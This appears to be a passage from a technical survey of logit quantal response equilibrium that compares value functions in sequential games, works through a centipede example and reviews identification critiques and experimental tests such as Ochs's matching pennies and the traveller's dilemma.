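The choice of value function matters more to a researcher who wants to infer payoffs from behaviour. Suppose a player can stop and get 0, or continue to a choice between two actions that both pay 0, and we see the player continue half the time. With policy-based values and τ = 1, we would conclude that continuing itself has a payoff of 0. With soft values, the later choice is worth log 2 ≈ 0.693, so continuing itself must have a payoff of −0.693. Estimates of precision also depend on the value used in the model. Pham and colleagues fit an average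 λ of 7.2 to human drivers, with a higher λ for merging on highways than for unprotected left turns, but these estimates are not directly comparable with a λ estimated from an AQRE.

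## Optimal values, and one game solved in each way

A player can also treat noise as something that only affects the present. Suppose each player knows that the others will keep making mistakes, but expects to make none personally after the current move. The current choice is still a softmax, now of optimal values:

π_i(a | s) = exp(λQ_i(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ_i(s, b)),

V_i(s) = max Q_i(s, b),

where the sum and the maximum run over player i's actions b. Q_i(s, a) contains V_i at the next state and averages over the other players' actual, noisy policies. If these equations hold for all players at once, we can call the policies an optimal-value equilibrium.

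In the project game at λ = 1, A's last decision is worth 2 to A because A expects to finish the project for certain. B expects A to spoil it 12 per cent of the time and contributes with probability 0.682, as before. Entering is therefore worth 0.682 · 2 = 1.363 to A, who enters with probability 0.590, compared with 0.550 under policy-based values and 0.611 under soft values.

Every finite game with discounting has such an equilibrium, by the same fixed-point argument as for the other two values. The argument requires a player's optimal values to change continuously with the other players' policies. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) prove this in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*. There may be several equilibria, as with soft values.

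Yongacoglu and colleagues also describe Q-learning, a standard method for learning optimal values from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving payoff r and reaching state s′, the program moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, b). The maximum is taken over the next action b, so the update uses the value of the best next action even if the program often tries others. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the estimates converge to the optimal values under mild conditions. A program that then chooses by softmax behaves like the player described above. If all the players are learning at once, the estimates may never converge.

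### Mistaken beliefs about later play

The players in an optimal-value equilibrium disagree about one another. In the project game, A knows that B contributes with probability 0.682. It would be 0.731 if B were as confident as A that A will finish, so A must think, wrongly, that B underestimates A. A expects 1.363 from entering but gets 1.201 on average, and someone who played often enough would notice the difference. A's overconfidence is more plausible in a newcomer, or in someone who intends to take more care later and overestimates how much it will help.

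A simpler rule assumes that everyone's later play will be perfect. The analyst finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, calculates what each action is worth if everyone follows that equilibrium from the next move on, and applies a softmax to these Nash values. In the project game, A enters and B contributes, each with probability 0.731. Players who choose this way misjudge both their own later play and their opponents', because they expect perfect play when everyone's choices are noisy.

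The rule works badly when players move at the same time. In Ochs's game with unequal prizes, the Nash equilibrium makes both players indifferent between their two actions. Under a softmax of the Nash values, each player therefore chooses each action half the time, whatever the prizes and λ are. The own-payoff effect disappears, and Column's probability of Left stays at 0.5 as λ grows instead of approaching the Nash value of 0.2.

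### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

Game theorists had already considered players who trust themselves more than others. In Selten's perfect equilibrium for game trees, players allow for trembles, which are mistakes with vanishingly small probability, in their own later decisions as well as in other players'. In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium of 1984, players still allow for others' mistakes but plan as if they could make no future mistakes themselves (Hansen and Lund, 2021, *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium*).

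Jean-François Mertens defended the change with a voting game. Two players vote on which of them will do an easy task, and both get 1 if it is done correctly and 0 otherwise. If they vote for the same player, that player does it. If each votes for themselves, one of them is chosen at random, and if each votes for the other, an outsider does it with no risk of error. A player who is certain to do the task correctly never gains by voting for the other. But in every perfect equilibrium, at least one player may do so, because that player considers their own mistakes at least as likely as the other's. The logit versions differ in the same way. At λ = 1, players vote for themselves with probability 0.464 under policy-based values and 0.517 under optimal values.

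Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, object that quasi-perfection goes too far. Their example is the earlier choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a menu of 1 and 0. Taking the menu is quasi-perfect, although the player might then choose 0 by mistake and can't get more than 1. They propose that players consider their own future mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's. Such a player takes the sure payoff and, as player 1 in van Damme's example, makes the easy choice rather than leaving an identical one to player 2.

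Optimal-value equilibria need not approach a quasi-perfect equilibrium as λ grows. In van Damme's example at λ = 1, player 1 values keeping control at 1 and leaving the choice to player 2 at 0.731, and so keeps control with probability 0.567. As λ grows, player 2's mistakes become rare so quickly that λ times the difference in value goes to zero. The probability of keeping control therefore returns to one half, whereas in the quasi-perfect equilibrium player 1 always keeps control.

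The same problem separates the softmax from quasi-proper equilibrium, a stricter concept that Hansen and Lund study. Quasi-proper equilibrium also ranks actions by their optimal values against noisy opponents, but it requires a worse action to be at most ε times as likely as a better one, however small the difference in value, as ε goes to zero. Under the softmax, a difference of d gives a ratio of exp(−λd), which stays near 1 if d shrinks fast enough as λ grows. Such cases depend on coincidences in the payoffs. Blume and Meier note that the sequential, perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs.

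### Optimal values as a model of human choice

Researchers who infer people's payoffs from their behaviour often assume a softmax over optimal values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) calls this "Boltzmann rationality" and lists it as one of the three models behind most such methods, along with exact optimality and the entropy model that leads to soft values. In the Boltzmann model, a lone decision-maker has mistaken beliefs only about their own later choices.

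Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, apply the idea to drivers who react to one another. Their model values each action by taking a maximum over the driver's own later actions and an average over the other drivers' noisy actions, then applies a softmax to these values to get the driver's choice probabilities. Drivers differ in how far they reason, so the model is not an equilibrium. Level 0 drivers are short-sighted, and a driver at any higher level expects the others to be exactly one level below. Tian and colleagues estimate both levels and payoffs from recorded traffic, and report that their model explains the drivers' behaviour better than one that assigns the roles of leader and follower in advance.

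If two successive levels behave identically, their policies form an optimal-value equilibrium. In a game with four moves in a row, where everyone sees all earlier moves, the levels reach such an equilibrium by level 4. Level 1 plays the last move as in the equilibrium, level 2 plays the last two moves that way, and so on back to the first move.

### A four-move game

The following game is a short centipede. A and B take turns, and each can stop the game or go on.

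| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at the first move | 1 | 0 |
| B stops at the second move | 0 | 1 |
| A stops at the third move | 2 | 0 |
| B stops at the fourth move | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 2 |

With perfect play, B would stop at the fourth move, since 3 is more than 2. A would therefore stop at the third, B at the second and A at the first. We now set λ = 1 and work backwards with each kind of value.

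**At the fourth move**, stopping is worth 3 to B and going is worth 2. No moves follow, so B goes with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 in every version.

**Third move.** Stopping is worth 2 to A. Going is worth 0.269 · 4 + 0.731 · 1 = 1.807, because B goes at the fourth move with probability 0.269. A has no later decision, so policy-based, optimal and soft values all give A the same probability of going, 0.452.

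At the second move, B gets 1 by stopping. If B goes, A stops at the third move with probability 0.548, and B gets 0. With probability 0.452, A goes and B reaches the fourth move, which is worth 2.731 to B with policy-based values, 3 with optimal values and 3.313 with soft values. Going at the second move is therefore worth 1.234, 1.356 or 1.497 respectively, so B goes with probability 0.558, 0.588 or 0.622.

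At the first move, stopping is worth 1 to A. Going earns A nothing if B stops, and otherwise leads to the third move, which A values at 1.913, 2 or 2.601. With B's probabilities from the previous step, going is worth 1.068, 1.176 or 1.617, so A goes with probability 0.517, 0.544 or 0.650.

With Nash values, everyone expects the next player to stop. Going then always looks worse by 1 than stopping, so each player goes with probability 0.269 at every move. The last two columns of the table give the players' average payoffs, excluding shocks.

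| Value of later play | First move: A goes | Second: B goes | Third: A goes | Fourth: B goes | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.452 | 0.269 | 1.035 | 0.584 |
| Optimal | 0.544 | 0.588 | 0.452 | 0.269 | 1.068 | 0.619 |
| Soft | 0.650 | 0.622 | 0.452 | 0.269 | 1.123 | 0.744 |
| Nash | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.872 | 0.250 |

Players with soft values earn the most in this game, although the player with soft values had the lowest average payoff in the choice between a sure payoff and a menu. They do well here because a player who goes on gives the other a chance at a larger pot. With soft values, both A and B earn more than under perfect play, where A gets 1 and B gets nothing.

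The first three versions match on the last two moves and differ more towards the start. At the second move, the difference comes only from how B values B's own last decision. At the first, A's value for the third move and B's changed behaviour also matter. Replacing policy-based values with soft ones raises A's value of going by 0.550, of which 0.384 comes from A's higher value for the third move and the rest from B's greater willingness to go on. Replacing them with optimal values raises it by only 0.108, and more than half of that comes from B's greater willingness to go on. The difference need not keep growing in longer games, since a decision that play rarely reaches has little effect on earlier moves.

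The optimal results are much closer to the policy-based ones than to the soft ones. At the third move, A's two actions are almost equally good, so the average is only 0.087 below the better action's value, while the log-sum-exp is 0.601 above it. Etesami and Straehle (2020), in *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents*, use the average in their Markov games and point out this bias in the log-sum-exp. The difference is a bias only if the log-sum-exp is meant to approximate the value of the best action, not if the noise is private taste.

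### More precision and less

The next table shows the probability that A goes at the first move for different values of λ. The λ = 0 row gives the limit as λ falls to zero.

| λ | Policy-based | Optimal | Soft | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.526 | 0.642 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.650 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

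At high λ, all four versions approach perfect play. The probability with soft values falls quickly, from 0.650 at λ = 1 to 0.362 at λ = 2.

At low λ, three of the versions approach uniformly random choice. The version with soft values does not, for the same reason as in the project game. Its choice probabilities can also remain different from the others at high λ if two later actions are exactly tied. For example, a player who chooses between a payoff of 0 and a menu of two payoffs of 0 takes the menu with probability two thirds at every λ, even though the soft value of the menu approaches 0 as λ grows.

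Greater precision can lower a soft value while improving play. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, B's average payoff at the fourth move rises from 2.731 to 2.881, but its soft value falls from 3.313 to 3.063. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* warns programmers that lowering the temperature during training can reduce the reported value without making the policy worse, because the entropy bonus shrinks.

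If no player can move more than once, optimal values give the same equilibria as policy-based and soft values at every λ. Nash values can still give different predictions, because they also ignore the mistakes of players who move later. For example, A has no further moves after the third move, where it goes with probability 0.269 under Nash values and 0.452 under the other three.

### Estimating λ and payoffs with the wrong value

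Suppose a researcher records many plays of the four-move game by people who have policy-based values and λ = 1. The researcher knows the payoffs and estimates λ from all the moves by maximum likelihood. The estimate will be about 1.06 if the researcher assumes optimal values and about 1.5 if the researcher assumes soft values. Soft values with λ = 1 predict that players go on too often in the early moves, and a higher λ corrects for this. But the higher λ also predicts that B goes on 18 per cent of the time at the fourth move, when the true rate is 27 per cent.

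The error with Nash values is much larger. The players go on in slightly more than half of all their decisions, but with Nash values, any positive λ predicts less than half. The researcher would therefore estimate λ = 0 and conclude that the players choose at random. If the players instead have soft values and λ = 1, a researcher who assumes policy-based values will estimate λ at about 0.88.

Assuming the wrong values can make the estimate of λ too high or too low, depending on the game. Suppose a person with policy-based values and λ = 1 chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and continuing to a later choice between 2 and 0. They continue with probability 0.682. From this probability, a researcher would estimate λ at 0.76 with optimal values and 0.37 with soft values. Both estimates are too low because continuing is already the better option and both assumptions overstate its value, so a lower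 λ is enough to explain the person's choices. Researchers can check the assumed values by estimating λ from final decisions, which don't depend on later play. If that λ doesn't fit the earlier moves, the assumed values may be wrong, although generosity or an unstable λ could also explain the mismatch.

When payoffs are also unknown, assuming the wrong λ does less harm than assuming the wrong kind of value. Skalse and Abate prove that a researcher who assumes a softmax over optimal values with the wrong λ still infers payoffs that rank all policies correctly. No other error in the model of behaviour guarantees a correct ranking. A similar result holds for the entropy model, so a researcher who assumes one of these models when the data come from the other can infer a wrong ranking.

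A weaker guarantee covers more kinds of behaviour. If people most often take the action with the highest optimal value, a researcher who assumes a softmax over optimal values will correctly infer which policies are best, whatever the exact probabilities. People with soft values can violate this condition. At λ = 1 they choose a menu of 1 and 0 over a sure 1.1 with probability 0.553. A researcher who knew λ and the payoffs in the menu but assumed optimal values would estimate the sure payoff as 0.787 and wrongly conclude that the menu was better. People with policy-based values can violate the condition by undervaluing a menu, for example by preferring a sure 1 to a menu of 1.1 and 0.

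These results describe exact agreement. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred payoffs. In the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they point out that this matters less to someone who only wants to imitate the observed behaviour, since payoffs that misrepresent a person's preferences may still help to reproduce what the person does.

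## What logit equilibrium rules out

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model would have fitted some other data badly. Haile and colleagues proved that if shock distributions may differ between a player's actions, or if the shocks may depend on one another, QRE can fit any frequencies from a single game, as long as every action occurs. Logit equilibrium rules out much more, though how much depends on the game and on whether λ must be the same across games.

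### Shocks that fit anything

QRE requires each player to take the action with the highest sum of expected payoff and shock, but it does not specify the shock distribution beyond a mean of zero. Once we know how often the other players take each action, a player's expected payoffs are fixed numbers. For any fixed payoffs, some distribution of mean-zero shocks makes the player choose the actions with any given positive probabilities. We can therefore pick a distribution for each player that makes their observed frequencies a response to the other players' observed frequencies, so the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

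The third premise is the surprising one. Take the earlier game in which a match on Up pays Row 4, and suppose Row chooses Up 10 per cent of the time and Column chooses Left 40 per cent of the time. Both players mostly take their worse action, since Up is worth 1 more to Row than Down, and Left is worth 0.8 more to Column than Right. To make this an equilibrium, give Up and Left no shock at all, and give the other two actions these shocks:

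| Action | Positive shock | Negative shock |
|---|---|---|
| Down | +2 with probability 0.9 | −18 with probability 0.1 |
| Right | +1 with probability 0.6 | −1.5 with probability 0.4 |

Both shocks have a mean of zero, but Down beats Up whenever its shock is +2, which happens 90 per cent of the time, and Right beats Left 60 per cent of the time. Haile and colleagues get the same result with smooth distributions.

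Requiring every action to have the same shock distribution doesn't help if the shocks can depend on each other. Suppose the shock to Up is drawn uniformly from the range −10 to 10, and the shock to Down is 2 higher, or 18 lower if adding 2 would take it above 10. Each shock on its own is then uniform over that range. But Down's shock is 2 higher than Up's 90 per cent of the time and 18 lower otherwise, as in the table, so Row again chooses Up 10 per cent of the time.

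If any payoffs can fit any frequencies, researchers who don't know the payoffs also can't learn anything about them from the frequencies in one game. Haile and colleagues concluded that a good fit in one game means little without further assumptions about the shocks, not that QRE is wrong.

### What identical, independent shocks exclude

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications already assume that shocks are independent and identically distributed. They add that the same objection would apply to the logit and probit models that economists routinely use for individual decisions. With two actions, the assumption makes each shock equally likely to be larger. A player therefore chooses the better action more than half the time, which rules out the example above. The regularity axioms, which Goeree and colleagues developed in response to an early draft of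 the criticism, also rule out the example, without any assumption about shocks.

In some games this excludes little. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. Suppose each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and the other player gets 0. Any cooperation rate below one half is then a logit equilibrium for some λ. According to the primer, QRE has "some empirical content, but not much" here.

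A second game, a battle of the sexes, gives a sharper prediction. Both players get 0 if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 6 and the one who chose A gets 2. When both players choose A with probability p, the expected payoff of A minus that of B is 2 − 8p. The Nash equilibrium value of p is therefore 0.25, and with independent, identically distributed shocks the equilibrium values lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

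Suppose people cooperate 20 per cent of the time in the first game and choose A 30 per cent of the time in the second. Logit can produce either rate alone, but the first requires λ = 0.33 and the second λ = 2.12. If λ were 0.33 in both games, people would choose A 40 per cent of the time, and if it were 2.12, they would cooperate about twice in 10,000 choices. Assuming only identical shocks allows one eighth of all combinations of the two rates, while logit with a common λ allows only those on a curve.

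Logit is usually more restrictive when players have more actions, but not always. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper in which each player has three actions but almost never takes one of them unless λ is very low. As λ varies, the equilibrium passes through nearly every split of the remaining probability between the other two actions that favours the Nash action. A good logit fit in this game therefore shows little more than that players prefer the better of two actions. Haile and colleagues recommend computing the whole range of possible predictions before interpreting a fit.

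### What identifies λ

For a choice between two actions, the softmax gives λ directly as the logarithm of the odds divided by the payoff difference. In the game with the prize of 4, each player provides a separate estimate:

λ = log(p/(1 − p))/(5q − 1) from Row, and λ = log(q/(1 − q))/(1 − 2p) from Column,

where p is again the frequency of Up and q that of Left. Suppose an experimenter observes p = 0.70 and q = 0.35. Row's choices imply λ = 1.13 and Column's imply 1.55. If both players have the same λ, these numbers should differ only by sampling error, so the comparison is itself a test. With equally many observations of each player, maximum likelihood gives a compromise of about 1.3, which predicts 0.73 and 0.35.

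The estimate of λ depends on payoff differences. If q is close to 0.2, Up and Down are almost equally good for Row, so Row's choices contain almost no information about λ. In ordinary matching pennies, players choose uniformly at every λ, so even unlimited data cannot identify it.

λ depends on the units of the payoffs. This is harmless when researchers only restate the same payoffs in different units, but it matters when the experimenter pays ten times as much. If λ stays at 1, the predicted probability of Up falls from 0.722 to 0.568. If people instead behave as before, the new estimate of λ is 0.1. In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found no effect of payoff scale in matching pennies games.

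In *Stochastic Equilibria* (2022), Friedman proves that no other noise distribution avoids this problem as long as choices depend only on payoff differences. Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 1. Doubling both payoffs increases the difference from 2 to 4, as does raising only the better payoff to 5. A player who responds to that improvement must also respond to the doubling. The power rule avoids this problem, but under that rule, adding a fixed payment to every outcome changes choices.

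A λ estimated in one game might also fail in another because the subjects or the methods of payment differ, as the primer mentions. Several studies find that the best-fitting λ changes as players gain experience. If players are averse to risk and the researcher uses money as the payoff, λ may absorb part of the resulting error. According to Haile and colleagues, most studies with several versions of a game estimate a new λ for each one. This improves the fit but gives up the restriction that a common λ would impose.

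### Testing without the logit formula

Researchers can instead let the noise take any form, provided it stays the same across games. The expected largest total M(u) is convex, and its slopes are the choice probabilities. If a player's expected payoffs change from u to u′ and the probabilities from p to p′, convexity implies

Σ (p′(a) − p(a))(u′(a) − u(a)) ≥ 0.

In logit equilibrium, players do not shift, on balance, towards actions that have become relatively worse. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) uses conditions of this kind, including versions for longer sequences of games. Its test rejects QRE in pooled data from matching pennies experiments, but fails to reject it for more than half of the individual subjects.

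That test uses money as the measure of utility. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024, Bank of Canada working paper) estimates both utility and noise without assuming the form of either. It uses the following game, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | m₁, 8 | 8, 16 |
| **Bottom** | 8, m₂ | 16, 8 |

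Suppose the experimenter holds m₁ fixed and varies m₂. This changes player 2's probability of Left, q, but not the value of any outcome to player 1. For any utility function u, the advantage of Top is

[u(m₁) − u(8)]q − [u(16) − u(8)](1 − q),

which is a straight line in q. Player 1 chooses Top with probability F(advantage), where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the shocks. Any curvature in the relation between q and player 1's choices, once we undo F, should therefore disappear. This determines the shape of F, apart from its location and scale.

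The unit of utility sets the scale. To find the location, the experimenter can set m₁ = 16 and look at cases where q is one half. Top and Bottom then offer the same chances of 8 and 16, so any preference between them must come from the noise. Once F is known, the experimenter can recover the utility function from the straight lines. Repeating the exercise with a different m₁ gives another estimate of F, which must match the first if QRE holds with unchanging noise.

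Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 students in Vienna in December 2022. Both prizes took even values from 10 to 48, which gave 400 different games. Each student played 200 games in the same role against changing opponents, which gave 10,000 decisions per role. The table shows their test results. For the pooled data, any χ² statistic above 12.6 rejects QRE at the 5 per cent level.

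| Utility | Noise | χ², pooled data | Participants for whom quantal response is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to money | Logistic | 245.7 | 70% |
| Any form | Logistic | 181.5 | about 50% |
| Equal to money | Any form | 94.7 | about 50% |
| Any form | Any form | 93.8 | 30% |

The test rejects even the most flexible version in the pooled data, although that version comes close to the observed frequencies. With this many decisions, the test can detect small deviations. The individual results are more favourable, and some of the remaining 30 per cent are probably false rejections. In simulations with 200 decisions per player, the flexible test rejected genuine quantal response 8 to 13 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5.

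The estimated noise differs clearly from the logistic distribution that logit implies. Small and very large errors are more common than under a logistic distribution, and moderate ones are rarer. The noise is also off-centre, with participants acting as if the action at the top of their screen were worth about €3 more than it was. Independent, identical shocks cannot produce this bias. Utility was close to linear in money except for prizes above about €40.

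Part of the departure from logit may come from pooling people with different precision. Suppose half the players have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 3. When one action is better by 1, they choose it 79 per cent of the time on average, the same rate as a single logit player with λ = 1.31. When it is better by 4, the group makes a mistake 6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for the single player. A mixture of logit players therefore makes too many large errors to fit logit with a single λ. Pooling can't explain why logit is also rejected for individual participants. Those rejections could reflect a different shape of noise, concern for the other player's payoff, or wrong beliefs.

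### Noise in beliefs

In Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, each player always takes a best response, but to a randomly drawn belief about what the others do. The belief is equally likely to be above or below the true probability of an opponent's action, and it tends to rise when that probability rises. In equilibrium, best responses to these random beliefs produce the true probabilities.

In the game with the prize of 4, Row chooses Up if the belief it draws about the probability of Left is above 0.2, and Column chooses Left if the belief it draws about the probability of Up is below 0.5. Friedman's version for applications generates these beliefs by adding normal noise to the log-odds of the true probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, Row chooses Up with probability 0.65 and Column chooses Left with probability 0.27. Multiplying all payoffs by ten changes neither threshold,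 so the prediction stays the same.

Friedman proves that noisy beliefs allow exactly the same outcomes as the regularity axioms in any single game of the matching pennies type. In this game, both allow 15 per cent of possible combinations. Noisy beliefs also imply the own-payoff effect, so neither observation shows whether the noise is in beliefs or in actions.

Dominated actions distinguish logit equilibrium from noisy belief equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to every belief, so noisy belief equilibrium rules out cooperation entirely. Friedman gives a less obvious example by adding a third action for each player to the game with the prize of 4. Column's new action always gives Column −1. Row's new action gives Row Z if Column also takes its new action and −1 otherwise. In noisy belief equilibrium, neither player takes their new action, whatever Z is.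 In a logit equilibrium with λ = 1, raising Z from 0 to 20 increases the probability of Row's new action from about 0.06 to 0.42.

A single dominated choice would thus refute the basic model, so Friedman also considers a version in which players sometimes choose completely at random. In this version, mistakes still cannot become more common when they reduce the player's payoff by less. In an experiment by Goeree and Holt, a second player could punish the first at a cost of either 60 or 2, and punished more often when it cost 2. Logit predicts this difference, but the model with noisy beliefs and random mistakes does not, since the player who punishes moves last and has no belief to get wrong. Friedman also acknowledges that assuming payoff scale has no effect may be too extreme, because some experiments with very large stakes have found one.

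### Keeping only the order of choices

*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2021) drops the numerical response function. Its equilibrium is a set of choices and a set of beliefs. Players must choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and their beliefs must rank those actions by expected payoff in the same order as their opponents' true behaviour would. The beliefs need not be accurate, and there is no λ to estimate.

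In the game with the prize of 4, the set of choices has Row choosing Up with probability above 0.5 and Column choosing Left with probability between 0.2 and 0.5. This is the rectangle of regular QRE, and Friedman and Mauersberger note that the two theories allow the same choices in general. The set of beliefs is larger. Row may believe that Column chooses Left with any probability above 0.2, including 0.9, because Up is still the better action. Beliefs below 0.2 are excluded because they make Down better.

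M equilibrium still rules out choosing a worse action more often than a better one. This restriction gets tighter as the number of actions grows. If a player has three actions with a known order of payoffs, only one sixth of the possible choice probabilities match that order, and with four actions one twenty-fourth do. Unlike noisy belief equilibrium, M equilibrium allows players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but less than half the time.

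It restricts changes between games less. Raising Row's prize from 4 to 9 widens the permitted range for Left to 0.1–0.5 but leaves the range for Up unchanged. Row could choose Up 90 per cent of the time when the prize is 4 and 60 per cent when it is 9, and both frequencies would be permitted. A regular QRE with the same response functions in both games rules out this fall. *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises the choice sets as unrealistically large even in simple games, but finds the condition on beliefs too strict because it requires players to rank even the inferior actions correctly.

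## How well logit equilibrium describes play

In experiments with one-shot games, logit equilibrium usually comes closer to people's choices than Nash equilibrium does. But the best-fitting λ differs between games, and sometimes between early and late rounds of the same game. In games with several moves, logit predictions tend to match the direction of behaviour but can be far off in size.

### One experiment, two estimates

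In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit equilibrium to several published experiments by maximum likelihood. One was Ochs's version of matching pennies, in which a match on Up pays Row four times as much as a match on Down. They divided its 52 rounds into four blocks and converted the payoffs into 1982 US cents. For each block, they searched the curve of logit equilibria for the point that made the observed choices most likely.

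Solving for an equilibrium can be slow in large games, so in 2005 Bajari and Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut for auction data. The researcher calculates what each action would have earned on average against the opponents' observed choices and treats these payoffs as fixed. The researcher then only has to find the λ at which a softmax of those payoffs best fits the data, which is quick even with hundreds of actions. If the players are in a logit equilibrium, this method and the full equilibrium method both give estimates that approach the true λ as the data accumulate.

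The two methods can give very different results when there is little data or the model is wrong. Bland and Turocy applied both to Ochs's experiment. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the probability of Up, then of Left.

| Rounds | Observed | Full equilibrium | λ | Fixed payoffs | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.615, 0.383 | 1.85 | 0.557, 0.485 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 0.601, 0.439 | 1.52 |
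| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 0.617, 0.383 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.5, 0.2 | ∞ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Nash equilibrium predicts 0.5 and 0.2 throughout. In the third block, the full equilibrium method matches both frequencies almost exactly.

The first block shows how the methods differ. Row chose Up only slightly more than half the time, so Right was worth just 0.06 cents more to Column than Left. Yet Column chose Right 63 per cent of the time. In the fixed-payoff method, a λ high enough to produce such a strong preference from such a small difference would also predict far too much Up from Row. The fitted λ is therefore low, and the method predicts that Column chooses Right only 52 per cent of the time. The full equilibrium method can raise Row's predicted probability of Up to 0.615, which makes Right worth 0.26 cents more than Left. Its prediction for Column is then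 nearly correct, but its prediction for Row is wrong.

In the last block, the full equilibrium method estimates λ = ∞ and the fixed-payoff method estimates λ = 0. Both players chose their worse action more often. Left was common enough to make Up the better choice for Row, and Up was rare enough to make Left the better choice for Column. No logit equilibrium has this pattern. The full equilibrium method picks the most likely point on its curve, which here is the Nash end. The fixed-payoff method sets λ so that the predicted choices would earn the two players as much in total as their real choices did, and in these four rounds they earned less than they would have by choosing at random. Bland and Turocy show that this method can return λ = 0 in this game even if play is arbitrarily close to the Nash equilibrium. The estimate of λ = ∞ is equally poor evidence that players had stopped making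 mistakes.

In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates but not their log-likelihood of −1747 for the first block. Turocy assumed 2,048 plays, but the same frequencies give the published figure with 1,280 plays, so the sample was probably smaller than Turocy assumed.

Turocy also simulated 100 experiments, each with 50 plays of this game drawn from its logit equilibrium at λ = 1.5. The estimates of λ averaged 1.50 with the full equilibrium method and 1.35 with fixed payoffs. Individual estimates ranged from 0 to above 5 with either method, so 50 plays are too few to estimate λ precisely.

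Fixed payoffs can raise or lower the estimate of λ. Bland and Turocy prove that fixed payoffs raise it in some games where one action is always better. In the earlier stag hunt where hare pays 1, they lower it. If one hunter chooses stag 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, full equilibrium gives λ = 0.63 and fixed payoffs give 0.57. Turocy argues that this bias may be tolerable, because the logit model is most useful for estimating other things, such as aversion to risk. It would then matter more whether fixed payoffs distort those estimates too.

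### Claims for lost luggage and twelve small games

Ochs's game tests whether people respond to their own payoffs. The traveller's dilemma is a harder test for Nash equilibrium, which predicts the lowest possible claim however small the penalty for claiming more. Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, let students claim between 80 and 200 cents in each of ten rounds and varied the bonus and penalty between groups. The table compares average claims in the last five rounds with the logit equilibrium at τ = 8.3 cents, the value they estimated from all the groups together.

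| Bonus and penalty (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |
| Logit equilibrium | 183 | 174 | 149 | 133 | 95 | 88 |
| Nash equilibrium | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With a single noise parameter, the model accounts for the fall in claims from near the top of the range to near the bottom as the penalty rises. Its prediction is off by 30 cents when the penalty is 20, and it cannot explain why claims were higher at 25 than at 20. The groups were small, so that reversal may be due to chance.

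Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, ran a much larger comparison, in which 864 people each played one of twelve games for 200 rounds. Every game had two actions per player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise. In the first game, the Nash probabilities of Up and Left are 0.091 and 0.909, and the observed frequencies were 0.079 and 0.690. Bland and Turocy estimate λ = 1.23 for this game, which gives logit equilibrium probabilities of 0.038 and 0.671. Logit equilibrium therefore fits the row player slightly worse than Nash does, and the column player much better.

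Selten and Chmura compared logit and Nash equilibrium with three other concepts. Impulse balance equilibrium described play best. In this concept, players feel a pull towards the action that would have paid more last time, and their choice probabilities balance these pulls. Logit came fourth, ahead of only Nash. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011 and found errors in the calculations, including those for logit. After correction, Nash equilibrium still did worst, but the other four concepts performed about equally well. They also pointed out that impulse balance builds in loss aversion by counting losses double. In other experiments they examined, the rival concepts did better than impulse balance once loss aversion was added to them too.

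The twelve games are good evidence against Nash equilibrium, but they do not show that logit noise in particular explains the departures from it. A common λ is also unusually likely to fit these games, because their payoffs are similar in size. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 estimates of λ varied more. Turocy reports that they were about 1.3 for a game with four actions per player, about 0.25 for one with five, and 1.6 to 3.3 for the first three blocks of Ochs's experiment.

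### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Fitting a model's parameters, such as λ, to the same choices the model is supposed to explain makes it look better than it is. A fairer test is to estimate the parameters from some choices and predict the rest. The main alternatives to logit equilibrium in such tests are models in which people have mistaken beliefs.

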